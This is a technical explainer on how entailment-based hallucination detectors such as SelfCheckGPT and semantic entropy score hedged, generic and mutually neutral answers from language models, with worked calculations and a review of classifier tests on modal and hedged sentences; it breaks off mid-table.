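# How entailment-based consistency detectors score hedged and generic language-model answers

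## Background on entailment labels, sampled answers, and hedged or generic replies

Large language models sometimes state false things in fluent, assured prose, which researchers call hallucination. Checking every statement against a reference source is slow, and many questions have no such source. One family of detectors instead relies on the model alone, asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers, on the theory that a model that lacks the relevant information will answer differently each time. Entailment-based consistency detectors make the comparison with a classifier, which judges whether one answer follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This works most naturally on answers that make definite claims, but many answers are hedged or generic.

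In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born. The replies included three different dates in 1958, all wrong (the correct date is December 1). The table shows those replies alongside two invented sets of answers to the same question.

| Kind of answer | First sample | Second sample | Third sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific (real replies) | March 22, 1958 | May 19, 1958 | August 15, 1958 |
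| Hedged (invented) | It may have been March 22, 1958 | Possibly May 19, 1958 | Perhaps August 15, 1958 |
| Generic (invented) | Some time in the twentieth century | During the twentieth century | In the last century |

Only the specific answers look inconsistent, because a person has just one birthday. The hedged answers give the same three dates only as possibilities, so a speaker could assert all three answers without contradiction. The generic answers agree completely and are true, but they would be equally true of most living adults. A model without information about the birthday could produce any row of the table.

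### The three entailment labels

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair entailment, neutral or contradiction. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) defines a pair as entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true, and neutral otherwise.

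*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of each label in its instructions to the corpus's writers. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which could be true of the scene but need not be.

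Entailment labels depend on the order of the two sentences. "He was born on March 22, 1958" entails "He was born in 1958", but the reverse pair is neutral because the year does not determine the exact date.

Classifiers learn these labels from large collections of human-written pairs. Bowman and colleagues built the first large collection, the Stanford corpus SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers read photo captions without seeing the photos, and for each caption wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Williams and colleagues used much the same procedure for MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs and takes its starting sentences from ten genres of written and spoken English, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls.

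The "might be true" instruction asked for a sentence whose truth the caption leaves open, but the sentence itself could be blunt, like the one about the puppies. The neutral label therefore describes the relation between two texts, not how sure either of them sounds. SNLI has very few sentences that sound unsure. Williams and colleagues found modal verbs, such as "may" and "might", in under 1% of SNLI's development pairs against 28% of MultiNLI's, and verbs of belief, such as "think", in under 1% against 19%. The modal count also includes "can" and "will", which often don't express uncertainty, so it overstates how much hedging a classifier trained on MultiNLI has seen. Neither dataset's writers were asked to compare two unsure answers to the same question.

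The label for a pair of sentences can depend on whether they describe the same thing, which caused difficulty in building these collections. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat, and is neutral towards it otherwise. Sampled answers to one question usually avoid this difficulty because the question determines what they are all about.

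### Why detectors sample several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same question asked twice can produce two different answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this variation to test whether a model has learned a fact. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data mentions Messi many times may put a high probability on "footballer", so that repeated draws are alike. After "John Smith is a", the distribution may be flat, and each draw can produce a different profession. The sampling assumption, which generalises from such cases, is that facts the model has learned recur from sample to sample, while invented claims vary and may contradict one another.

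Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, and limit their method to these. A misconception learned in training will recur in every sample, and they say that their method does not guarantee factuality. Later descriptions are sometimes looser. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, describes agreement among samples as "suggesting factual grounding".

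The assumption also applies only to claims that could easily have been different. "John Smith is a man" would recur in nearly every sample, though a model can generate it without information about any particular John Smith.

Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT, a family of detectors, on this assumption. The model writes a main answer and then further samples, 20 in the original experiments. Each sentence of the main answer gets a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less support from the samples. The five variants differ in how they compare the sentence with the samples. The NLI variant takes each sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, then averages the classifier's probability of contradiction across the samples. It is therefore a contradiction-based check, which flags a sentence only when samples contradict it. Manakul and colleagues tested the family on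 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly false. The annotators graded accuracy and had no category for vague or tentative sentences.

Semantic entropy scores the whole set of samples at once. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group two answers together only if each entails the other, which makes this an equivalence-based check. They then compute the entropy of the groups, which is zero when there is one group and grows as the answers spread over more. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% and "London" 10%. The entropy is 0.94. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the first two answers form one group with 90% of the probability, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

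The grouping step has trouble with answers that differ only in their level of detail. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when BSkyB's digital service launched. Some sampled answers gave October 1, 1998 and another gave only 1998. The classifier put these in separate groups, so the method rated the model as uncertain even though its answers did not conflict. The reverse happened with a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. According to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system", a broader answer that means something different in this context. Whether a general answer counts as agreeing with a more specific one therefore depends on the classifier and the question.

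### Hedged answers, generic answers and refusals

A hedged answer states a claim but weakens the commitment to it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure that commitment as decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on the answer. In their example, an answer flatly calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The claim about his birth year is less decisive, but it is as specific as it would be without the hedge and can still be checked.

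A generic answer is a weak claim, though the model may state it firmly. For example, "He was born in the twentieth century" has no hedge and its decisiveness is close to 1, but it is uninformative because it rules out little. In their work on levels of detail, Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if it could come from the question's template alone, with the name blanked out. "Earth" is a trivial answer to the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, while "England", "Essex" and "Westcliff-on-Sea" are increasingly specific. Genericness is therefore a matter of degree, and a coarse answer can be the best one available. The three wrong birthdays for Mark Bils all share the correct year, 1958.

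A refusal makes no claim about the matter, but the literature does not consistently separate refusals from hedges, so a published figure for "hedging" may be a count of refusals. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer but counts expressions of uncertainty as one form of it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) gives both "I don't know" and "I am not sure" as examples of abstention. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the "hedging rate" is the share of questions that a model did not attempt, a category that *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) had labelled "not attempted". *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses separate grading prompts for hedging and refusal, but its definition of hedging includes opposing arguments as well as doubt.

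When Yona and colleagues told models to hedge wherever they were uncertain, the models also left more questions unanswered, with the share rising from 1% to 10%. When told only to answer in at most one sentence, none of the models hedged, even on questions where their sampled answers disagreed. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave "long, convoluted and highly hedged answers" unless told otherwise, so for their test on biographies they asked it to use as few words as possible. Their GPT-4 results therefore come from answers in which the prompt had largely suppressed hedging.

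GPT-4 also refused to answer often enough in that test that Farquhar and colleagues added a special rule. If more than half the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", they set the uncertainty to its maximum. Without such a rule, identical refusals could form one cluster and be scored as low uncertainty. Because the rule matches only those four strings, it would miss a hedged reply such as "it depends on several factors".

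### How studies score a detector

Most experiments on these detectors report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible wrong-right pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair counts as half, so a detector that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5, no better than guessing.

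Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors, including semantic entropy and the NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT, on four newer open-weight models. Their figures for question answering were lower, at about 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy and 0.63 to 0.74 for the SelfCheckGPT variant. The two studies used different questions and numbers of samples, so the drop has several possible causes.

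Neither figure is specific to hedged or generic answers. Li and colleagues had a language model grade each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and then excluded the abstentions. Hedged and generic answers had to receive one of these three labels. If the grader marks "some time in the twentieth century" as correct, a detector that does not flag it is counted as right.

### The two claims

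The first claim to test is that NLI classifiers mostly label pairs of hedged statements neutral. If they do, a contradiction-based check will find few contradictions between hedged answers, although the effect on the score depends on how each formula treats the neutral label. The table's middle row makes the claim plausible, but a comparison can also disregard the hedge. Yona and colleagues extract the bare assertion from each answer before a language model compares them, and they count "Probably 1955" as contradicting a birth year of 1961. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) explains semantic entropy with an example that puts "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" in the same group. The example is an illustration rather than a measured result, but it suggests that hedged answers making the same claim may count as agreement.

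The second claim is that a detector treats uniformly generic samples as confident agreement. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes the general problem that models trained to follow instructions may vary little in meaning even when they are uncertain. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each of 790 questions and grouped the answers by shared wording. For 40% of the questions, all ten samples fell into a single cluster. Semantic entropy on those questions is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The single-cluster rate does not distinguish ten repetitions of one wrong date from ten ways of saying "in the last century", so it shows that agreement can be uninformative about correctness, but not how often generic wording is the reason.

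## What the scoring formulas imply for neutral pairs and identical samples

Both claims depend on how a detector converts labels into a score. The published formulas are simple enough to work through by hand, assuming that pairs of hedged answers are labeled neutral and that pairs of generic answers are labeled as entailing each other. The calculations show how a detector would score those labels, but not how often real answers receive them.

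### SelfCheckGPT without the neutral class

An NLI classifier's raw output is three numbers called logits, one for each label. The usual way to get probabilities is to exponentiate each logit and divide it by the sum of all three. Manakul and colleagues changed this step for the NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT. They kept only the entailment logit E and the contradiction logit C, so that a sentence's score against one sample is

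exp(C) / [exp(E) + exp(C)]

and its final score is the average over all the samples. They point out that this keeps the score between 0 and 1, though the ordinary three-way probability would stay within those bounds too.

The two-way score depends only on the difference between C and E, so an overwhelmingly neutral pair can still get almost any score, as three invented pairs show.

| Entailment logit | Neutral logit | Contradiction logit | Probability of neutral | Three-way probability of contradiction | SelfCheckGPT score |
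|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

A classifier with these outputs would label all three pairs neutral. If the detector's alarm threshold were 0.5, it would pass the first pair and flag the last, while the middle pair would score exactly 0.5.

The relative probabilities of entailment and contradiction might still carry information when a pair is classified as neutral. If two hedged answers name different dates, a classifier may give neutral the highest probability but rate contradiction as more likely than entailment, and the two-way formula would then produce a high score. However, training does little to make this difference reliable, because the usual loss for a neutral pair depends only on the probability of the neutral label, not on how the remaining probability is split between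 the other two.

Averaging over samples adds another ambiguity. A sentence scores 0.5 if all 20 samples are neutral towards it with equal outer logits, but also if ten samples clearly support it and ten clearly contradict it. The model's answers conflict only in the second case.

Hedging produces some of the neutral pairs here, but a sampled passage that omits the fact is also neutral towards the sentence.

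In the prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT, a language model replaces the classifier. Manakul and colleagues ask it whether the sample supports the sentence, and count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. GPT-3 answered yes or no 98% of the time in their initial tests. The question has no separate option for neutral, so when a sample neither supports nor contradicts the sentence, the literal answer is "no", which scores the same as a contradiction. If a model's hedged answers are all neutral towards one another, the prompt variant gives the main answer a score of 1, while the NLI variant could give it almost any score.

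Neither variant compares the samples with one another, so both can miss contradictions among them when the main answer is generic. Suppose the main answer is "Mark Bils was born in the twentieth century" and the samples give three different dates in 1958. Each date entails the main answer, so both variants score it near 0. The low score is not a factual error, because the sentence is true, but it hides the model's inconsistency about the exact date.

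The result changes if the roles are reversed, with "March 22, 1958" as the main answer and "the twentieth century" in every sample. All the pairs are then neutral. The prompt variant gives a score of 1, and the NLI variant's score depends on the difference between the entailment and contradiction logits.

### Versions that keep the neutral class

Li and colleagues implemented the NLI variant differently for their 2026 benchmark, OpenHalDet. They take the contradiction probability from the full three-way distribution and average it over the samples for each sentence. The whole answer's score is the highest of these averages.

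With this formula, the middle pair in the table contributes 0.03 instead of 0.50. Neutral pairs now score much like entailed ones, so an answer made up entirely of hedged sentences can score close to 0. In a mixed answer, taking the maximum means that one definite sentence that the samples contradict sets the score for the whole answer, however many hedged sentences surround it.

The benchmark's results for SelfCheckGPT therefore come from a detector that scores neutral pairs differently from the original. A hedged answer that scores 0.5 in one version may score 0.03 in the other, which could change its rank among the answers and so affect the AUROC.

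The three-way approach also appears in UQLM, an open-source library for estimating confidence in language-model answers. CVS Health's *Non-Contradiction Probability*, a page of the library's documentation, gives the formula

1 − average of [P(a contradicts b) + P(b contradicts a)] / 2

where *a* is the original response, *b* is a sampled one, and the average runs over all the samples. High values here mean confidence, not suspicion. If both directions have logits of 0.5, 4 and 0.5, the pair gets 0.97.

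CVS Health also provides a score that averages the probability of entailment in the two directions. The same pair scores 0.03, where 1 again means strong agreement. A developer chooses between the two scores by changing one word in the settings, a choice that determines whether the library reports near-perfect consistency or almost none for a set of mutually neutral hedged answers.

A generic answer paired with a specific one falls between these extremes. The specific answer entails the generic one, but the reverse direction is neutral. The entailment score is then around 0.5, while the non-contradiction score stays close to 1.

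### How semantic entropy scores a set of answers

Kuhn and colleagues calculate semantic entropy in these steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster. The classifier reads the question together with each answer and judges the pair in both directions.
4. If both labels are entailment, add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster qualifies, start a new one.
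5. Repeat until every answer has a cluster, then calculate the entropy of the clusters.

The entropy is

SE = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of a cluster and the sum runs over all the clusters. Farquhar and colleagues also introduced a discrete version for models that do not reveal their token probabilities. In that version p is simply the share of sampled answers in the cluster, so a cluster with three of the ten answers has a p of 0.3.

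Ten restatements of one generic answer form a single cluster with a p of 1, so the score is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible. Ten hedged answers that are all neutral towards one another form ten clusters with a p of 0.1 each, so the score is −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = ln 10, or about 2.30. This is the highest score ten samples can produce, and ten dates that all contradict one another would get it too. The clustering rule merges two answers only if both labels are entailment, so neutral and contradiction have the same effect.

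The hedged answers score 2.30 only if they make different claims. Ten versions of "It may have been March 22, 1958" would form one cluster and score 0, just as ten firm statements of that date would.

A score of 0 also requires the classifier to recognise every restatement. If it misses one in ten, the answers split into clusters of nine and one, and the score rises to 0.33. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025), a human annotator sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 short questions by meaning. On questions where the annotator put every answer in one group, clustering with an NLI classifier matched the annotator's judgement on 89% of pairs. These answers were brief and specific, such as the name of a continent. The figure might be lower for generic answers, which have more possible wordings.

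A score of 0 can also be partly luck. If a model gives the same generic answer 90% of the time and a specific one otherwise, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten samples are all generic, and the score is then 0 even though the model's answers vary. McCabe and colleagues found that discrete semantic entropy tends to be too low at ordinary sample sizes because the samples miss some of the possible meanings.

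One standard correction, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, cannot help at either extreme. It estimates the number of meanings as

k × n / (n − f)

where n is the number of samples, k the number of clusters and f the number of clusters with a single member. Ten agreeing answers give 1 × 10 / 10, which is still one meaning. Ten mutually neutral answers give a division by zero. McCabe and colleagues handle the second case with a separate estimate based on the classifier's entailment probabilities.

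### Versions that use token probabilities

When token probabilities are available, Farquhar and colleagues calculate each cluster's p by adding up the probabilities of its answers and dividing by the total for all clusters. If all the answers fall in one cluster, p is still 1 and the score is still 0. If they fall in several clusters and some answers are much more probable than others, the score is lower than in the discrete version.

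Li and colleagues weight each sampled answer by its share of the total probability. If one hedged answer has a probability of 0.1 and nine other answers have 0.001 each, the score is 0.47 even when no two answers share a cluster, compared with 2.30 if all ten were weighted equally.

Such cases may be rare. McCabe and colleagues compared cluster probabilities computed from token probabilities with those computed from simple counts, using five models and four question sets. On average, switching between the two methods moved at most about 5% of the probability between clusters. But they asked the models for a single brief sentence, and longer hedged answers could vary more in probability.

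The original 2023 estimator does not divide by the total. Kuhn and colleagues take the logarithm of each cluster's summed probability, average the results over the clusters and reverse the sign. Suppose a model words a generic answer in ten different ways, each with a probability of 0.01. These answers form one cluster with a summed probability of 0.1, so the score is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Ten mutually neutral hedged answers with the same probabilities form ten clusters and score −ln 0.01, or 4.61. Agreement still lowers the score by ln 10, but no longer to 0.

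*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, from the LM-Polygraph library of uncertainty measures, still uses undivided sums by default, though it averages over answers instead of clusters. The two examples above give the same results.

The default setting counts every copy of a repeated answer, so ten identical answers with a probability of 0.5 each have a summed probability of 5 and a score of −1.61. A generic answer repeated word for word can look much more certain than one that the model rephrases each time. LM-Polygraph has an option that counts each wording once and another that uses cluster frequencies. With frequencies and its default averaging, it reproduces the discrete version, in which answers that agree score 0 whether they are repeated or rephrased.

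Samples with identical meanings therefore score 0 under the discrete version of semantic entropy and under the 2024 version that divides by the total, but not under every version.

### Answers that entail each other in only one direction

The strict two-way rule separates answers that differ only in detail, such as the full date and the year alone in the BSkyB example. Farquhar and colleagues print three of the sampled answers, two with the full date and one with only the year. If these three were the whole sample, they would score 0.64, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three answers that all differ.

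Hedging can produce the same pattern. "It was 1958" arguably entails "It was probably 1958", but the reverse does not hold. If a model names 1958 in all ten answers, five firm and five hedged, a classifier that registers the hedge would produce two clusters and a score of 0.69, while one that ignores it would produce one cluster and a score of 0.

Farquhar and colleagues used a more permissive rule for their biography test, which [split long answers into separate claims](#) before checking them.

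They merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They made this change because DeBERTa, the classifier in that test, missed slightly more entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

| Labels in the two directions | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment and entailment | Merge | Merge |
| Entailment and neutral | Keep apart | Merge |
| Neutral and neutral | Keep apart | Keep apart |
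| Contradiction in either direction | Keep apart | Keep apart |

The relaxed rule would put all the BSkyB answers in one cluster, and would also group "It was 1958" with "It was probably 1958". It would not change how hedged answers that are neutral in both directions are clustered, so ten of those would still score 2.30.

Its effect on generic answers is less desirable. Suppose six of ten answers to the question about Mark Bils are "in the twentieth century" and the other four each give a different date in 1958. Each date entails the generic answer, the generic answer is neutral towards each date, and the dates contradict one another.

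Under the strict rule, the six generic answers form one cluster and each date forms its own. The score is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 1.23.

Under the relaxed rule, the score depends on which answer comes first. If a generic answer comes first, the algorithm compares every later answer with it, finds entailment in at least one direction, and puts all ten in the same cluster. The score is then 0, even though four of the answers give contradictory dates. If a date comes first, the six generic answers join its cluster, but the other three dates contradict it and form their own clusters. This gives clusters of seven, one, one and one, and a score of about 0.94. In a random order, a generic answer comes first 60% of the time, so the detector would usually report complete agreement.

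### Why the order of the answers can matter

Clusters are independent of the order in which answers are processed only if the relation used to form them is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Two-way entailment is transitive in principle. Kuhn and colleagues rely on this when they compare a new answer with just one member of each cluster, since any other member should give the same result.

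The relaxed rule is not transitive, even with a perfect classifier. "March 22, 1958" matches the generic answer "in the twentieth century", which matches "May 19, 1958", but the two dates contradict each other. A hedge that lists alternatives can also link contradictory answers. "It was 1958 or 1959" follows from either year, so it can bring two conflicting years into one cluster.

Comparing each new answer with every member of a cluster would prevent this. In the example with six generic answers and four dates, no cluster could hold two dates, and the score would be 0.94 regardless of the order of the answers. The generic answers would still be grouped with an arbitrary date.

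The strict rule can fail because classifiers make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the clusters might depend on the order of comparison. They saw no problem when they inspected the output, but their data consisted of short answers to trivia and reading-comprehension questions.

Hedged answers allow more gradual shifts in meaning. A classifier might treat "It was 1958" as equivalent to "It was almost certainly 1958", and that as equivalent to "It was probably 1958", but not treat the first and last as equivalent. All three would share a cluster if "It was almost certainly 1958" came first, but "It was probably 1958" would end up alone if "It was 1958" came first.

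### Contradiction-based and equivalence-based checks

The two families of detector differ most clearly on neutral pairs. A contradiction-based check that keeps the three-way probability adds almost nothing to the suspicion score for a neutral pair, while an equivalence-based check counts the pair as a disagreement.

Kernel language entropy, an extension of semantic entropy that McCabe and colleagues include in their comparison, gives neutral pairs an intermediate weight. It replaces the clusters with a network of weighted links. Each direction of a pair adds 1 to the link's weight for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so the weight is 2 if both directions are entailment, 1 if both are neutral and 0 if both are contradiction. The method converts the network into a matrix and calculates an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues.

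With McCabe and colleagues' settings, ten answers with the same weight w on every link produce one eigenvalue of 1 and nine of exp(−3w). When these are scaled to sum to 1, their entropy is 0.15 if every pair of answers is equivalent, 1.30 if every pair is neutral, and 2.30 if every pair is contradictory.

The table compares the formulas for ten answers when every pair has the same relation. For the first three scores, one of the ten serves as the main answer.

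| Score (higher means more suspect) | All contradictory | All neutral | All equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way contradiction probability (OpenHalDet) | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI variant | Near 1 | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Near 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Kernel language entropy | 2.30 | 1.30 | 0.15 |

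Each treatment of neutral pairs fails in some cases. If a model gives three different wrong birthdays for Mark Bils, all hedged, semantic entropy correctly gives the set its maximum score, while the three-way contradiction probability stays low and misses the errors. The contradiction probability works better when a question has several right answers, such as a request to name a continent. "Asia" and "Europe" are both correct and neither rules out the other, but semantic entropy counts them as separate meanings, so its score rises. McCabe and colleagues therefore describe these methods as indicators of semantic diversity, which need not imply error.

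By contrast, the choice between the two families does not affect how generic answers score. Every score in the last column is at or near its minimum, whether the ten equivalent answers give the correct birthday or only the correct century. None of the formulas has a term for how much an answer rules out.

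## Tests of entailment classifiers on hedged, modal and vague sentences

The calculations above assumed the classifier's labels without testing them. Researchers have tested classifiers on hedged, modal and vague sentences since at least 2017, but nearly always with a hedge in only one sentence of each pair. The correct label depends on how strong the hedge is.

### Which labels are correct

"It may have been 1958" and "It may not have been 1958" are compatible, because a speaker who doesn't know the year can sincerely say both. The correct label is neutral in both directions. "It was probably 1958" and "It probably wasn't 1958" conflict. If "probably" means a probability above one half, they can't both be true, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. Two claims that someone was "probably" born on different dates conflict for the same reason.

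Comparing a hedged answer with an unhedged one is harder, because a hedge describes what the speaker knows. "It was March 22" is consistent with "It may have been May 19" if the second speaker knows less than the first. But NLI annotation usually treats the premise as known. Williams and colleagues asked for contradictions that were false or inappropriate whenever the premise was true, and suggesting May 19 to someone who knows the date was March 22 is inappropriate. The table also treats the premise as known.

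| Pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Label with first as premise | Label with second as premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged, hedged | It may have been 1958 | It may not have been 1958 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Hedged, hedged | It may have been March 22 | It may have been May 19 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Hedged, hedged | It was probably March 22 | It was probably May 19 | Contradiction | Contradiction |
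| Hedged, hedged | It was probably 1958 | It may have been 1958 | Entailment | Neutral |
| Flat, hedged | It was 1958 | It was probably 1958 | Entailment | Neutral |
| Flat, hedged | It was March 22 | It was probably May 19 | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Specific, generic | It was March 22, 1958 | It was in the twentieth century | Entailment | Neutral |

When an unhedged answer and a hedged answer give different dates, the correct label depends on which one is the premise. "It was March 22" contradicts "It was probably May 19", but the reverse doesn't hold, because "probably May 19" leaves March 22 possible. SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant uses the sample as the premise, so with correct labels an unhedged sample would count against a hedged main answer, but a hedged sample would not count against an unhedged main answer.

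Some inconsistencies don't show up when answers are compared in pairs. If three answers each give a different date a 40% chance, any two of them are compatible, but the three probabilities add up to 120%.

Modal verbs are also an unreliable sign of hedging. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) includes examples of "may" and "must" that express permission or duty, such as "may I borrow it please", and others that express a judgement of likelihood, such as "they must have run away". The sense can change the label, because "You may leave" and "You may not leave" contradict each other when they are about permission but not when they are about likelihood. The position of the negation matters too. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of modal reasoning, distinguishes "might not" from the denial that something is possible. "It might not have been 1958"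 is compatible with "It might have been 1958", but "It can't have been 1958" isn't.

### Tests from 2017 to 2023

In an early test reported in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) tagged 1,000 MultiNLI pairs by the kinds of language they contained. Four classifiers scored between 65% and 76% on pairs with a modal verb, close to their overall accuracy of about 67% to 74%.

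That is weak evidence about how classifiers handle hedges, because the modal verb often had no bearing on the label. In one example, the premise is that government saving "may put downward pressure on interest rates", but the hypothesis is only about whether saving increases the resources available for investment, so a classifier could ignore "may" and still label the pair correctly.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set that checks whether classifiers rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence entails every complete clause inside it. This assumption holds for "Certainly the lawyers resigned", which entails "The lawyers resigned", but fails when "certainly" is replaced with "probably" or "supposedly".

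The tests used four classifiers trained on MultiNLI and 1,000 pairs generated from each sentence template. The classifiers were BERT, a pretrained language model that was then state of the art, and three older neural networks. Guessing would score 50%.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does the premise entail it? | BERT accuracy | Older networks' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager | The lawyers advised the manager | Yes | 100% | 98–100% |
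| Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | No | 8% | 0% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | No | 22% | 0–1% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author | The athletes saw the author | No | 1% | 1–20% |

The "said that" template also covers verbs such as "believed" and "thought", which language models use in hedges like "I think he was born in 1961". The "or" template resembles an answer that gives two possible years.

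When the classifiers got a "probably" pair in HANS wrong, they almost always labeled it entailment. A classifier that ignores "probably" might also treat two different hedged dates as unhedged and label them a contradiction. A contradiction-based check would then catch the conflict, contrary to the claim that hedged pairs mostly come out neutral. This is a guess, because HANS has no pairs in which both sentences are hedged. The DeBERTa classifier that Farquhar and colleagues used is also newer than the four tested on HANS.

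The training data was largely at fault. McCoy and colleagues found 1,004 pairs in MultiNLI's training set that fit the clause shortcut and only 58 that contradicted it. When they added 30,000 HANS-style examples, BERT did very well on HANS and kept its accuracy of about 84% on MultiNLI. It also did well on the adverb templates when the added examples excluded them, so it had learned something more general than the templates.

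HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one "non-entailment" label. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, kept all three labels and tested language models instead of trained classifiers. They took 100 pairs in which the hypothesis repeats the premise, and added each of nine adverbs, including "probably", "possibly" and "allegedly", to the premise. The correct label for all 900 resulting pairs is neutral. They also tested pairs in which one sentence is less specific than the other.

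| Example pair | Correct label | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | LLaMA 2 70B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" → "These persons were inhabiting the home" | Neutral | 5% | 9% | 38% | 9% | 100% |
| "Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth" → "Someone has given birth" | Entailment | 39% | 53% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| "She planted blue and purple pansies" → "She planted pansies" | Entailment | 25% | 43% | 70% | 36% | 89% |
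| "Susan made a dress for Jill" → "Susan made a long dress for Jill" | Neutral | 28% | 42% | 56% | 35% | 94% |

As in HANS, the most common mistake on hedged premises was to ignore the hedge. GPT-4 labelled 61% of these pairs as entailment, and the other three models in the table labelled 78% to 90% that way. Contradiction labels were rarer, at 1% for GPT-4 and 18% for GPT-3.5. An earlier version of GPT-4 did better, with 70% of its labels correct.

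Hedges such as "I hope" and "I suspect" caused similar errors. When Basmov and colleagues put such phrases in front of the sentences about named people, GPT-4 still labelled 97% of the pairs as entailment, even though a sentence like "I hope Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth" does not entail that anyone has given birth.

Pairs that differ in specificity are relevant to generic answers. An equivalence-based check should keep "a dress" apart from "a long dress", because only the second entails the first. GPT-4 also labelled the reverse direction as entailment in 33% of such pairs, so a detector using it as the classifier would sometimes have merged a vaguer answer with a more specific one. GPT-3.5 labelled half of the pairs as contradictions, which would make a model look inconsistent when its answers differed only in detail.

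Even the vaguer sentences in this test make a definite claim, unlike an answer such as "it depends on several factors". *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level* (Kovatchev, 2022) describes a corpus that annotates entailment, contradiction and specificity separately, which would help in studying generic answers.

### Language models as judges of hedged claims

The models that Basmov and colleagues tested are now several generations old. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 newer models yes-or-no questions about "might", "probably" and "must". A typical prompt contains the statement "Savir is probably going to be at the party", followed by a question about whether it is true that Savir might be there. The benchmark has 14,320 prompts, and five of the inferences it covers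 are directly relevant to hedged answers.

| Inference | Valid? | Accuracy, all models pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Probably X, so X might be true | Yes | 74.3% |
| X must be true, so probably X | Yes | 63.3% |
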